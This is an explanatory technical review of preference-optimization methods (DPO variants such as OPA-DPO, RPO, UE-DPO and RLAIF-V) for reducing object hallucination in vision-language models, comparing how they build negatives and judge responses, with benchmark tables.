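Fu and colleagues use two kinds of negative besides the low-attention ones. For the first, GPT-4o-mini changes details in an accurate description so that they conflict with the image. LLaVA receives the false details before the question, and its wrong answer becomes the rejected response. The false details stay in the prompt during training, so the policy learns to describe the image correctly despite them.

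The second kind targets errors late in long descriptions. Fu and colleagues take an accurate description of more than 300 tokens, cut the last two sentences and have LLaVA continue from there three times in a row. LLaVA tends to finish quickly, so they prompt each continuation with a phrase such as "In addition" or "Moreover".

The three kinds total about 22,000 pairs. The table compares the result with other methods on LLaVA-1.5-7B. BPO uses the vision-language model's own language model to insert errors into accurate responses, and it also uses noisy images. Fu and colleagues say it trains on nearly 180,000 examples. The last two columns come from a separate test in which the models were told to write 800 words.

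| Training | Hal | Cover | Hal, 800 words | Cover, 800 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.1 | 51.8 | 45.1 | 54.4 |
| HA-DPO | 29.9 | 49.7 | 37.6 | 52.9 |
| SeVa | 35.6 | 53.4 | 43.4 | 57.8 |
| BPO | 33.5 | 58.8 | 55.3 | 65.1 |
| Fu and colleagues | 15.8 | 50.2 | 21.4 | 54.7 |

With the ordinary prompt, Fu and colleagues' model covers slightly less of each image than the original model. When both models write at length, their coverage is almost the same, but Fu and colleagues' model hallucinates in less than half as many responses. This is good evidence that the model did more than shorten its descriptions, at least for the objects AMBER lists. BPO's Hal score barely improves with the ordinary prompt, but its AMBER CHAIR falls from 7.6% to 5.0% while it covers much more of each image.

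Fu and colleagues' data contains only descriptions, so they take the rise in AMBER's yes/no F1 score, from 74.5 to 84.1, as a sign that they fixed a fundamental problem. But the original LLaVA-1.5 answers "yes" too often, so answering "no" more often could also raise this score. On POPE, F1 rose only from 86.1 to 86.8.

It is harder to tell which kind of pair was responsible for the improvement, because the amount of data also grew as each kind was added. The misleading prompts alone (6,000 pairs) left CHAIRs at 51.2. Adding the forced continuations (12,000 pairs in total) lowered it to 28.4, and adding the low-attention pairs (22,000 in total) lowered it to 16.6.

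In *When Prompts Override Vision*, Khayatan, Parekh and colleagues (2026) focus on questions that assume something false, such as "What colour is the dog's collar?" when the image shows a street with no dog. In their tests, LLaVA-1.5-7B correctly recognised 95% of the objects that were present, but rejected only 6% of the false assumptions. They conclude that misleading text causes more hallucinations than poor vision does.

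Khayatan and colleagues' method, HalluVL-DPO, uses hints to produce both responses. Given a hint that there is no dog, the model answers "There is no dog in the picture", which becomes the preferred response. Given the opposite hint, it answers "The collar is red", which becomes the rejected one. The training data also includes questions about objects that are present, plain yes/no questions and descriptions. The researchers generate the images with Stable Diffusion, which lets them specify what to leave out, and check the results with GroundingDINO. They train on 20,000 pairs.

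The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after training. The first two rows come from HalluScope, the paper's own benchmark, and the last two from CP-Bench.

| Question | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Is this object there? (present) | 94.9 → 87.4 | 93.3 → 93.4 |
| Is this object there? (plausible but absent) | 58.5 → 76.5 | 85.3 → 83.3 |
| Question assumes an absent object | 0.5 → 71.2 | 19.2 → 63.4 |
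| Question assumes a present object | 100 → 75.5 | 88.0 → 75.3 |

The last two rows together show that LLaVA learned to tell true assumptions from false ones. If it had learned to deny 71% of assumptions at random, it would have accepted only 29% of the true ones, but it accepted 75.5%. However, it also now denies, or refuses to answer about, a quarter of the objects that are really there. For example, when asked about the colour of a bicycle in the image, it may answer that there is no bicycle. It made no such errors on this benchmark before.

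LLaVA's CHAIRs score on descriptions fell from 53 to 12. Khayatan and colleagues don't report object recall, so it isn't clear how much of the drop came from LLaVA naming fewer objects.

### Picking the worst of several attempts

Nam and Jeong do not edit responses, partly because inserted errors may not be ones the model would make itself. Their method, ViPSy (vision-driven preference synthesis), gives the model some help with the image and then picks the best and worst of its responses.

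The model writes eight captions for a photograph, and an image generator makes a picture from each caption. A larger vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, compares each picture with the photograph, lists what they share, and merges the eight lists into one, called the visual cue. The original model then describes the photograph eight more times with the cue in its prompt, and the larger model picks the most and least accurate descriptions. Training uses only the photograph and the prompt without the cue.

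The cue is good at filtering out false objects, but it does little to recover omitted ones. In the street example, a caption might mention a man beside the bicycle. The generator would draw him, but the comparison would leave him out of the cue because he isn't in the photograph. A lamp post that none of the captions mention would usually be missing from the drawings, and therefore from the cue.

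Training on only 7,000 pairs cut LLaVA-1.5-7B's Object HalBench rate from 51.3% to 4.0% and its AMBER Hal score from 36.8 to 9.6. Without the cue, the figures fell to 7.6% and 19.7, so choosing between the model's own attempts accounts for much of the gain. Nam and Jeong report every AMBER description score except Cover. Their instructions to the judge ask that the preferred response avoid unsupported details, but not that it be complete.

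They do offer some evidence of better perception. On MMVP, a test of fine visual differences that CLIP tends to miss, accuracy rose from 23.3% to 30.6%. They also trained the image encoder, and a simple classifier using its output improved from 35.4% to 36.1% on ImageNet with two examples per category. That improvement seems much too small to explain a fourfold drop in Hal.

The gains were also smaller on newer models. Qwen2.5-VL-7B went from 9.0% to 7.6% on Object HalBench and from 26.4 to 23.3 on AMBER Hal. Yang and colleagues report a much larger drop on Object HalBench for the same model, from 15.0% to 2.8%. The different starting rates suggest that the two groups ran the test differently, so these results don't show which method is better.

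### What makes a negative useful

A false response can be a poor negative because the model would never have written it. Suppose that after "A red bicycle stands against a wall" the model gives "A man waits beside it" a probability of 30% and "An elephant waits beside it" a probability of one in a million. Lowering the log-probability of either sentence by 5 divides its probability by about 150. The sentence about the man drops from 30% to 0.2%, but the one about the elephant was already so rare that the model's output doesn't noticeably change. The DPO loss falls by the same amount in both cases because it depends on the change in log-probability.

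One way to find plausible objects is to count which ones appear together. Khayatan and colleagues do this for HalluScope with pointwise mutual information:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(a,b) = \log \frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

If bicycles appear in 5% of images, helmets in 2% and both together in 1%, they appear together 10 times as often as they would by chance (0.01/0.001). Their pointwise mutual information (PMI) is the natural log of that ratio, 2.3. A candidate object's score for an image is the sum of its positive PMI values with all the objects present. In a street scene, a helmet would score higher than an elephant.

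Yang and colleagues tested plausibility indirectly by masking random objects instead of the ones their model kept mentioning. The hallucination rate on Object HalBench was 9.3% with random masks and 4.0% with chosen ones. On their own benchmark, the model named the missing object in 37.2% of descriptions with random masks and 18.8% with chosen ones. Choosing which objects to mask therefore helped, but random masking already gave most of the improvement on Object HalBench. The rejected sentences in both versions were the model's own hallucinations, so this was a much milder test than inserting an implausible object such as an elephant.

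The two responses should also differ as little as possible apart from the error. When Yang and colleagues paired single sentences, the hallucination rate on Object HalBench was 4.0%, compared with 12.5% when they paired whole responses. Part of this difference may come from the amount of data, because single sentences gave several pairs per image and whole responses usually gave one.

Even a plausible rejected response can fail as a training example if the model can identify it by something other than its false content, such as its length. When Khayatan and colleagues used a hint for only one of the two descriptions, Qwen2-VL-7B's preferred descriptions averaged 95 tokens and its rejected ones 185. A program that always chose the shorter response would probably have been right most of the time without seeing the images. Training on these descriptions alone shortened the model's captions by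 more than 70%. The captions also contained fewer hallucinations, as shorter captions usually do.

They tried two remedies. Giving opposite hints for both descriptions brought the averages to 106 and 103 tokens. Replacing one sentence of an ordinary description with a false one, and letting the model finish, brought them to 173 and 172. Both remedies kept the trained model's captions closer to their original length, but a third of the descriptions in the final training data still came from the one-sided hints. Fu and colleagues had a similar problem: their ShareGPT4V captions were much longer than the low-attention negatives, so they had GPT-4o-mini shorten the captions to match.

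Chosen and rejected responses of equal length can still differ in superficial ways. Khayatan and colleagues insert false sentences built from ten templates, such as "The scene includes" followed by the object, so the policy could learn to avoid the template instead of the error. Fu and colleagues force continuations with phrases such as "In addition", which carry a similar risk. If these phrases stay in the rejected responses, training makes them less likely, and a model that rarely uses them will probably stop sooner. This might help explain why the low-attention pairs alone raised Cover to 57.3 while the full mixture left it at 50.2, though nobody has tested it.

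A model can also learn to recognise the preferred answer by its "no". Khayatan and colleagues had GPT-5 mini rate how strongly the two responses in each pair differed in meaning, then trained LLaVA on either 9,000 pairs with a moderate difference or 9,000 with a large one. With the large differences, the model correctly denied more plausible but absent objects (89.0% compared with 74.8%) but recognised fewer present ones (74.7% compared with 88.4%). The average of the two scores was about 82% in both cases, so the larger differences mainly made the model say no more often. This fits the researchers' explanation that many of those pairs had a denial as the preferred answer. They also made pairs in which both answers accept the object and the rejected one gets only a detail wrong, such as red lights instead of blue ones. Removing these pairs lowered the results on every benchmark.

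The worst negative is one that is true, because training then penalizes a correct observation. This would happen if a program added "There is a drain cover by the wall" to the description of the street and the photograph did show a drain cover. More plausible objects carry a higher risk because they are more likely to be in the picture. In one of Khayatan and colleagues' examples, a picture of a baseball game, the highest-ranked candidate for a plausible absent object was a baseball player. The picture did contain one, so their check moved on to the next candidate, a baseball cap.

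Such a check depends on the detector's accuracy. HII-DPO treats a sentence as a hallucination if GroundingDINO can't find an object the sentence names. A detector is more likely to miss a small drain cover than a bicycle, so its mistakes would teach the policy to leave out small and unusual things in particular.

Yang and colleagues found some evidence that ambiguous labels do harm. When they masked each object only once, parts of it sometimes remained visible, so it was unclear whether a sentence mentioning the object was false. The resulting model's hallucination rate on Object HalBench was 9.2%, compared with 4.0% when they repeated the masking until the detector found nothing. They didn't measure how many real objects either model left out, the error that penalizing true statements would probably increase most.

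## Training on the model's own responses or on rewritten ones

Some methods take the preferred response from the model's own attempts, others correct what the model wrote, and others use text from another source. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO*, argue that this choice largely determines how well DPO works, because a model trained with DPO learns well only from responses it was already fairly likely to write.

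### What counts as on-policy

In reinforcement learning, data is on-policy if the current policy generated it, and it becomes off-policy as soon as an update changes the policy. DPO usually trains on a fixed dataset, so Yang and colleagues use a looser definition. A response is on-policy if the reference model gives it more than a small probability $\epsilon$:

$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x) > \epsilon$$

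The paper doesn't give a value for $\epsilon$, and no single value would suit all responses, because a response's probability falls with its length. If a model gives each token a probability of 50%, a 10-token answer has a probability of about 1 in 1,000 and an 80-token description about 1 in $10^{24}$, even though the model may have written both. The paper's experiments use the average log-probability per token, which allows a fairer comparison.

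The strict and the loose definition disagree about several common kinds of training data.

| Response | Did the policy sample it for this prompt? | Is it likely under the reference model? |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own answer | Yes | Yes |
| Its own answer with one word corrected | No | Depends on that word |
| An answer by another model | No | Often not |
| The same answer, after fine-tuning on it | No | Yes, if the fine-tuned model is the reference |
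| Its own answer to a prompt with a hint, used without the hint | No | Depends on how much the hint changed |

Even a light correction can make a response off-policy. Suppose the model wrote that the bicycle is on the "left", a word it gave a probability of 60%, and an annotator changes it to "right", which had a probability of 30%. If the probabilities of the later words don't change, the response becomes half as likely. If "right" had a probability of only 1 in 100,000, the response would become 60,000 times less likely. In a 60-token description, that would lower the average log-probability per token by only 0.18, so the unlikely word can be hard to detect from the average.

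### The argument against off-policy data

The argument that the preferred and rejected responses should both be likely under the reference model has two premises. The first is that DPO hardly learns preferred responses that are very unlikely under the reference model, because its objective penalizes distance from that model. This would be a problem for corrected responses and for answers from other sources. The second is that training a model to reject errors it didn't make leaves its own errors in place.

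The second premise is easy to accept for implausible errors, such as an elephant in the street, but an inserted error can also be one the model often makes.

Yang and colleagues support the argument by comparing existing methods. RLAIF-V, which takes both responses in each preference pair from the model being trained and has another model judge them, lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's AMBER Hal score from 34.7 to 16.2. The score was 34.3 with POVID, which inserts errors, and 35.6 with HA-DPO, which corrects responses. But these methods also differ in their judges and training procedures, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of on-policy data.

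### How DPO treats an unlikely response

A language model never gives a response a probability of exactly zero, so the KL penalty stays finite. This contradicts the strongest form of the first premise, which is that DPO can never learn a response whose reference probability approaches zero because the KL divergence would become infinite. Under the formula for the optimal policy with $\beta = 0.1$, a response with a reference probability of $10^{-30}$ reaches a probability of one half if its reward is 6.9 points higher than that of the alternatives ($0.1 \times \ln 10^{30}$). In the Bradley–Terry model, such a response would win 99.9% of comparisons, which is demanding but possible.

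Unlikely responses aren't at a disadvantage in the first training step either. Every pair starts with a gradient weight of 1/2, so any difficulty must come from how the weight changes afterwards. The table shows a preferred response whose probability starts at $10^{-30}$, with $\beta = 0.1$ and the probability of the rejected response held fixed. The last two columns give the geometric mean probability per token for a response of 10 or 60 tokens.

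| Probability of the response | Margin | Weight | Per token, 10 tokens | Per token, 60 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-30}$ | 0 | 0.50 | 0.1% | 32% |
| $10^{-25}$ | 1.2 | 0.24 | 0.3% | 38% |
| $10^{-20}$ | 2.3 | 0.09 | 1% | 46% |
| $10^{-10}$ | 4.6 | 0.01 | 10% | 68% |

When the response's probability reaches $10^{-20}$, it has grown ten billion times and the weight has fallen to 0.09. If the response has only ten tokens, the model will still practically never write it. DPO measures progress as a ratio, so the pair's weight becomes small long before the model's output changes. By contrast, the probability of a short answer that starts at 10% can grow at most tenfold, and that increase alone leaves the weight at 0.44 or above.

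This supports a weaker version of the premise, that DPO learns unlikely responses slowly. It also matters less for long descriptions. A 60-token response with a probability of $10^{-20}$ has an average probability of 46% per token, which is ordinary for text a model writes itself. The problem then lies in the few words that are much less likely than the rest.

Yang and colleagues also found that DPO alone hardly changed the average log-probability of 200 heavily revised responses. The average KL divergence per token between the trained and the original 7-billion-parameter model was 0.039 after DPO alone, 0.276 after supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses, and 0.371 after fine-tuning followed by DPO. But the fine-tuning started from a learning rate of $2 \times 10^{-5}$, 20 times the rate they list for DPO, so DPO would probably have changed the model less whatever the data. The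 DPO stage also moved the fine-tuned model by only 0.025, even though the preferred responses had become more likely. These measurements therefore don't show that low probability limited DPO's effect.

### Fine-tuning before DPO

OPA-DPO (on-policy alignment DPO), the method that Yang and colleagues propose, makes the corrected responses likely before DPO begins. It has four steps:

1. LLaVA-1.5 responds to 4,800 prompts.
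2. GPT-4V checks each response sentence by sentence, rates how badly each sentence hallucinates and rewrites the false ones with as few changes as possible. It also sees a reference answer.
3. The researchers fine-tune LLaVA on the reference answers and the revised responses. They use LoRA, a technique that trains small added matrices instead of all the model's weights.
4. DPO starts from the fine-tuned model, which also becomes the new reference model. It trains the policy to prefer both the reference answer and the revised response to the original.

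Supervised fine-tuning can keep raising the probability of a correction because it has no weight that shrinks as the response becomes more likely. DPO then measures its margin from the fine-tuned model, so every pair starts again at a weight of 1/2. The KL penalty is as strict as before, but it now limits the distance from the fine-tuned model rather than the original one.

The final step adds two terms to the DPO loss. One compares the same response with an intact and a partly masked image. The other is an anchor, which discourages the preferred response from becoming less likely than it was at the start:

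$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{anchor}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}\right)$$

Without the anchor, 6.7% of the smaller model's AMBER descriptions got stuck repeating themselves, compared with 0.6% with it.

The method also weights sentences by GPT-4V's ratings, which is supposed to put more emphasis on the false ones. But the published weights are 2.5 for a sentence with no hallucination and 1.0 for one that is completely wrong, which would do the opposite. This may be a misprint.

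The table gives the results for LLaVA-1.5-7B in percent. The MMHal-Bench column is the share of answers with a hallucination.

| Training | Samples | AMBER Hal | AMBER Cover | Object HalBench, responses | MMHal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 34.7 | 51.6 | 55.7 | 61 |
| RLAIF-V | 16,000 | 16.2 | 50.4 | 16.0 | 38 |
| DPO without fine-tuning | 4,800 | 22.6 | 48.0 | 23.0 | Not reported |
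| Fine-tuning only | 4,800 | 23.2 | 52.8 | 28.0 | 52 |
| OPA-DPO | 4,800 | 11.6 | 47.9 | 13.0 | 45 |

Fine-tuning before DPO cuts the share of responses with a hallucination by about half on AMBER compared with DPO alone, while coverage stays almost the same. Naming fewer objects therefore doesn't explain the improvement.

It is less clear that fine-tuning before DPO helped by making the data on-policy, because it also gave the model more training. If the two stages worked independently, each would remove the same proportion of hallucinations with or without the other. On AMBER, fine-tuning alone leaves 67% of the original rate and DPO alone leaves 65%, so together they should leave about 44%, which is a Hal score of 15.1. The actual score of 11.6 is better, as we would expect if on-policy data helped. On Object HalBench, the actual score of 13.0% is slightly worse than the estimated 11.6%.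 The 13-billion-parameter model did better than estimated on both benchmarks (12.8 against an estimated 18.5 on AMBER, and 16.3 against 20.1 on Object HalBench). These results weakly suggest that fine-tuning makes DPO more effective, but much of the gain could come from the two stages helping independently.

OPA-DPO used less than a third as much data as RLAIF-V, and even with 600 samples it did better than most earlier methods on hallucination. But its reference answers were preferred responses from the RLAIF-V dataset, so it benefited from the work already done to select them. It also needed corrections from GPT-4V. RLAIF-V still hallucinated less on MMHal-Bench and had higher coverage on AMBER.

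Yang and colleagues acknowledge that OPA-DPO makes the model somewhat conservative. In one example, the original model describes three people walking through a field surrounded by trees, and the trained model leaves out the trees. On POPE's adversarial questions, precision rose from 89.1% to 95.6%, but accuracy fell from 84.9% to 82.6% because the model answered "yes" less often.

### Changing only the preferred response

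Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) ran a more direct test in *Optimizing LVLMs with On-Policy Data for Effective Hallucination Mitigation*, keeping the prompts and rejected responses the same and changing only where the preferred responses came from.

A classifier built from Qwen2-VL-7B is used to choose among the model's own responses. It receives the image, the question, a reference answer and a response, and estimates the probability that the response contains a hallucination. DeepSeek-V3, a text-only model, labeled the classifier's 8,400 training responses using object names from COCO instead of the images. The classifier agreed with DeepSeek-V3 on 90% of held-out cases, but this doesn't measure how often either agrees with people.

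LLaVA generates five responses to each prompt. The response with the lowest estimated probability of containing a hallucination becomes the preferred one, and the response with the highest becomes the rejected one. If all five are on the same side of 50%, the prompt is dropped, so that a false response isn't preferred just because the others are worse. Without this filter, the share of MMHal-Bench answers with a hallucination rose from 34% to 65%, even though there was nearly twice as much training data.

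The table compares the two sources of preferred responses. Both runs used standard DPO and started from a model that had already been through one round of training.

| Preferred response | Object HalBench, responses | Object HalBench, mentions | MMHal-Bench, answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this round | 48.7% | 14.6% | 50% |
| Reference answer | 24.3% | 7.2% | 48% |
| The model's own response | 13.7% | 3.5% | 34% |

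This is good evidence that the model's own responses make better preferred responses. But even the reference answers halved the hallucination rate on Object HalBench, which would be surprising if DPO could hardly learn from off-policy data. The reference answers also differ from the rejected responses in style, and perhaps in length. Such shallow differences would favour the model's own responses even if the reference answers' low probability weren't itself a problem. Yu and colleagues don't report coverage for this comparison.

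Their full method also gives more weight to pairs with a margin near zero, which lowered the Object HalBench rate only slightly, to 12.3%. With the full method, LLaVA-1.5-7B had an AMBER Hal score of 13.6 and a Cover score of 48.6. The drop on MMHal-Bench was larger, from 61% to 30%. This may be partly because DeepSeek had labeled the classifier's training data on the same 0-to-6 scale that the benchmark's judge uses.

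The method isn't purely on-policy, because the first round used reference answers as preferred responses. Yu and colleagues wanted this round to make the model's responses longer. As in OPA-DPO, the model was trained first on text written by others and then on text it was likely to generate.

### A proof that covers less than it claims

Yu and colleagues also make a formal claim that a model's dominant hallucinations survive off-policy training. Let $h$ be the false token that the model currently considers most likely and $c$ a true one. They claim that after a training step on some other token, the gap between them is at least as large as before:

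$$p_h^{\text{new}} - p_c^{\text{new}} \;\ge\; p_h^{\text{old}} - p_c^{\text{old}} \;\ge\; 0$$

If so, $h$ would remain ahead of $c$ however long training continued.

The proof covers a step of supervised fine-tuning, which has no rejected response, so it doesn't apply directly to DPO. It also leaves out the token that the step trains, which is often the word that should replace the hallucination. The proof also has a sign error near the end, since the preceding lines imply that the gap shrinks.

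A small example shows what actually happens. Language models compute a score for each token, called a logit, before converting the scores into probabilities. A training step on token $k^*$ changes the logit of token $k$ by

$$\Delta_k = \eta\,\big(\mathbb{1}[k = k^*] - p_k\big)$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $\mathbb{1}[k = k^*]$ is 1 for the trained token and 0 for the others. Suppose that the photograph shows a bicycle and a lamp post but no people, and that the training text continues with "lamp". With a step size of 1, the probabilities change as follows.

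| Next word | Before | After one step | After two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| "man" (false) | 60% | 41% | 25% |
| "bicycle" (true) | 30% | 28% | 19% |
| "lamp" (true, trained) | 10% | 31% | 56% |

"Man" stays ahead of "bicycle", as the claim predicts, but the gap falls from 30 points to 6. "Lamp" overtakes both, so a model that always picks the most likely word would no longer hallucinate. If the training steps are small enough, the untrained words keep their order. This is a limitation of learning from good examples alone, but it doesn't show that off-policy data can't correct a dominant error.

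### When both responses share an error

On-policy data, which consists of the model's own responses, is least informative about the model's most persistent errors because few pairs of responses differ on them. Suppose a model mentions a nonexistent man beside a bicycle in 90% of its descriptions of an image. If the descriptions are independent, two of them will both include the man 81% of the time, and exactly one will include him 18% of the time. With five descriptions, the chance that some include him and others don't rises to 41%. If the model mentions him 99% of the time, that chance is only 5%.

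*Reflective Preference Optimization (RPO)* (Zhao and Li, 2025) uses hints to create preference pairs. LLaVA first describes the image, and GPT-4V compares the description with a reference answer and writes a short hint about the main error, such as a reminder to focus on an object's colour. LLaVA then describes the image again with the hint in its prompt. The second description becomes the preferred response, and the first becomes the rejected one.

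The paper describes this as strictly on-policy because LLaVA writes both responses. But the DPO loss uses the preferred response's probability without the hint. If the hint raised the probability of mentioning the lamp post from 1% to 60%, the model would be trained on a response it would rarely give without the hint. RPO reduces this difference with an extra loss that brings the model's predictions without the hint closer to those with it. It also uses an anchor, as OPA-DPO does.

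Zhao and Li trained on 4,000 samples and tested three sources for the preferred response.

| Preferred response | Hal, 7B | Cover, 7B | Hal, 13B | Cover, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 34.7 | 51.6 | 31.8 | 51.9 |
| Reference answer | 16.1 | 44.3 | 17.7 | 45.9 |
| Own answer without a hint | 14.5 | 46.4 | 15.6 | 47.2 |
| Own answer with a hint | 10.5 | 49.5 | 11.9 | 53.3 |

Of the three sources, answers written with hints gave the lowest hallucination rates and the highest coverage. At 13 billion parameters, the model covered more than it did before training, so the lower hallucination rates are hard to explain by the model naming fewer things. The hints don't have to come from a very strong model. When Qwen3-VL-8B supplied them instead of GPT-4V, the smaller trained model's Hal score was 11.0.

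In the RPO experiment, the model's own unassisted answers worked only slightly better than reference answers. Hallucination rates on Object HalBench were 13.8% with the model's own answers and 15.4% with reference answers, compared with 13.7% and 24.3% in the test by Yu and colleagues. One possible reason for the smaller gap is that vision-language models wrote RPO's reference answers, which came from the RLAIF-V dataset, so they may have been closer to LLaVA's own style. The harm from off-policy data probably depends on how unfamiliar the data is to the model.

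### Knowledge the model lacks

Training only on a model's own responses also limits what it can learn. If the model mentions the lamp post in 1% of its descriptions, at least one of five descriptions will mention it only about 5% of the time. The classifier method drops prompts on which every response contains a hallucination, so the model gets no training on some of the hardest images. An outside author can supply the missing fact, and Yu and colleagues accept that off-policy preferred responses are more reliably free of hallucinations.

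The fine-tuning stage of OPA-DPO suggests that outside text can help. It raised Cover from 51.6 to 52.8 for the smaller model and from 51.9 to 54.1 for the larger one, and lowered Hal by about a third in both. DPO then reduced Cover to 47.9 and 48.3. By contrast, RLHF-V hallucinated much more after fine-tuning on long descriptions by GPT-4V. Light revisions of a model's own responses may be safer because they add fewer details the model can't recognize, although the two experiments also differ in other ways.

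Another option is to keep the off-policy responses and change how much each word counts. Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Exploratory Direct Preference Optimization for Multimodal Large Language Models*, do this with a method called UE-DPO. It looks for words that the model fails to connect with the image. For each word $a$ in a response, the model also predicts the next word from a blurred copy of the image, and its top guess is $\hat a$. The uncertainty is the difference between their logits when the model has the clear image $v$:

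$$u = \mathrm{logit}(\hat a \mid v) - \mathrm{logit}(a \mid v)$$

Suppose the preferred response continues with "lamp", but the model guesses "tree" from the blurred image. If the model still favours "tree" when given the clear image, with a logit of 6 for "tree" and 4 for "lamp", the uncertainty is 2.

In the preferred response, UE-DPO takes the 40% of words whose logits gain least from the clear image and multiplies their log-probabilities under the policy by a factor $\lambda$ of up to 1.3, which is larger for more uncertain words. In the rejected response, it reduces the penalty on uncertain words that do depend on the image, since some of them may be true.

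The log-probabilities under the reference model keep their normal weight, so the policy is held less closely to that model. In the formula for the optimal policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ becomes $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{1/\lambda}$, so with $\lambda = 1.3$ a word with a reference probability of 0.1% counts as if it had about 0.5%. This weighting also changes a pair's initial gradient weight. If ten words in the preferred response each have a log-probability of −5 and $\lambda = 1.2$, they lower the initial margin by 1. With no other adjustments, the pair then starts with a gradient weight of 0.73 instead of 0.50, which gives more influence to responses that would otherwise have little effect on DPO training.

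Zhang and colleagues compared UE-DPO with ordinary DPO on two existing datasets, using LLaVA-1.5-7B.

| Training data | AMBER Hal, DPO | AMBER Hal, UE-DPO | MMHal-Bench, DPO | MMHal-Bench, UE-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF-V, 5,700 pairs | 22.9 | 17.4 | 60% | 48% |
| RLAIF-V, 16,000 pairs | 13.4 | 12.5 | 38% | 37% |

The extra weight helped much more on the human corrections from RLHF-V. We would expect this if ordinary DPO neglects unlikely words in corrected responses, but the smaller dataset also left more room for improvement. UE-DPO also worked on a newer model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, whose Hal score fell from 44.4 to 22.6 with DPO and to 14.7 with UE-DPO. However, its accuracy on AMBER's yes/no questions fell from 90.0% to 85.1%, which the researchers attribute to fewer "yes" answers. They don't report Cover.

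Extra weight is also risky when the model can't see what a word refers to. In one UE-DPO example, the preferred response mentions other people, who are tiny figures in the distance. UE-DPO marks these words as uncertain and trains harder on them, although Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the model may be unable to perceive such small objects. In that case, the training could teach it to guess, as with the café sign.

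## Feedback from open models that check one claim at a time

Training a model on its own responses requires a judge that can tell which response contains fewer errors. The first large datasets used overall ratings from GPT-4V, a stronger proprietary model. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF-V*, replaced it with open models that check a response one claim at a time. (A claim is one checkable statement, such as "there is a dog".)

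### One rating for a whole response

*Silkie* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2023) introduced VLFeedback, a dataset built from about 80,000 prompts. Four models from a pool of twelve vision-language models answered each prompt, and GPT-4V rated every response from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, faithfulness to the image and ethics. In each pair, the response with the higher average rating became the preferred one. Li and colleagues trained Qwen-VL-Chat on these pairs with DPO to produce Silkie.

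Silkie scored 3.02 on MMHal-Bench, up from 2.89. In tests by Yu and colleagues, it hallucinated in 27.1% of Object HalBench responses, compared with 40.4% for Qwen-VL-Chat. *VLFeedback* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2024), an expanded version of the study, also reports results for a simpler method, supervised fine-tuning on GPT-4V's own responses. This gave a higher MMHal-Bench score, 3.30, but lowered results on two reasoning tests.

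A single rating is a coarse measure of a long response. GPT-4V's instructions define a 2 for faithfulness as some inaccuracies or minor deviations, and a 3 as moderately faithful with possible subtle inaccuracies. A long description could get either rating whether it has one wrong colour or three small errors. Averaging the three ratings can also let helpfulness outweigh faithfulness. A response rated 5 for helpfulness, 3 for faithfulness and 5 for ethics averages 4.33, so it beats a more faithful response rated 3, 4 and 5, which averages 4.

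GPT-4V's ratings for helpfulness and faithfulness had nearly the same distribution, and Li and colleagues suspect that a response's helpfulness raised its faithfulness rating. They also warn that GPT-4V may be biased towards its own detailed style. It gave its own responses an average of 4.59 for faithfulness, while no other model averaged more than 3.63. Annotators for RLHF-V had found hallucinations in nearly half of GPT-4V's responses to other prompts.

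Even so, GPT-4V's choices were about as reliable as a human annotator's. In the expanded study, it agreed with people on 76% of 200 comparisons, the same rate as between people. The bigger difficulty is that developers without access to a stronger proprietary model need another judge, and weaker models are much worse at rating whole responses.

### How RLAIF-V builds a preference pair

RLAIF-V makes the judge's task easier by dividing it into small questions. It comes from some of the same researchers as RLHF-V, and it works as follows:

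1. The model answers the same prompt several times with the same settings. Only the random seed changes, so the responses tend to share a style and differ mainly in content.
2. Llama 3 8B, a text-only language model, splits each response into separate claims and leaves out opinions. Yu and colleagues trained it for this task on examples from a larger Llama model.
3. The same language model turns each claim into a yes/no question.
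4. A vision-language model, the labeler, receives the image and one question at a time. The method records the probabilities that it answers yes and no.
5. The score of a response is minus the number of claims for which "no" is more likely than "yes".
6. Any two responses with different scores can form a pair, and the one with the higher score becomes the preferred response. The method randomly keeps at most two pairs per prompt.
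7. After DPO on these pairs, the trained model answers new prompts and the process starts again.

If a response $y$ has claims $c_1, \dots, c_m$, its score is

$$S(y) = -\sum_{j=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}\big[p_{\mathrm{no}}(c_j) > p_{\mathrm{yes}}(c_j)\big]$$

where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the model describes the photograph of the street with the red bicycle in two ways:

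- **A:** "A red bicycle stands against a brick wall on the right. A lamp post stands on the left."
- **B:** "A red bicycle stands against a brick wall. A man waits beside it. A second bicycle is parked up the street."

The table gives made-up probabilities from the labeler.

| Question | In response | Yes | No | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the bicycle red? | A and B | 0.96 | 0.03 | Accepted |
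| Is the bicycle against a brick wall? | A and B | 0.93 | 0.05 | Accepted |
| Is the bicycle on the right? | A | 0.81 | 0.15 | Accepted |
| Is there a lamp post on the left? | A | 0.45 | 0.51 | Rejected |
| Is a man waiting beside the bicycle? | B | 0.22 | 0.74 | Rejected |
| Is a second bicycle parked up the street? | B | 0.38 | 0.57 | Rejected |

A scores −1 and B scores −2, so A becomes the preferred response. This is the right choice, even though the labeler was wrong about the lamp post. The narrow rejection of the lamp post counts as much as the clear rejection of the man because the score depends only on which answer is more likely.

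Suppose a third response is "A red bicycle stands against a brick wall. What a peaceful scene!" The language model drops the opinion, and the labeler accepts the other two claims. This response scores 0 and beats both A and B, although it omits the lamp post.

To reduce the bias towards short responses, Yu and colleagues drop pairs in which the preferred response is too short. In the remaining data, the average lengths of preferred and rejected responses differ by less than one word. But two responses of equal length can still contain different numbers of claims.

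### What RLAIF-V achieved

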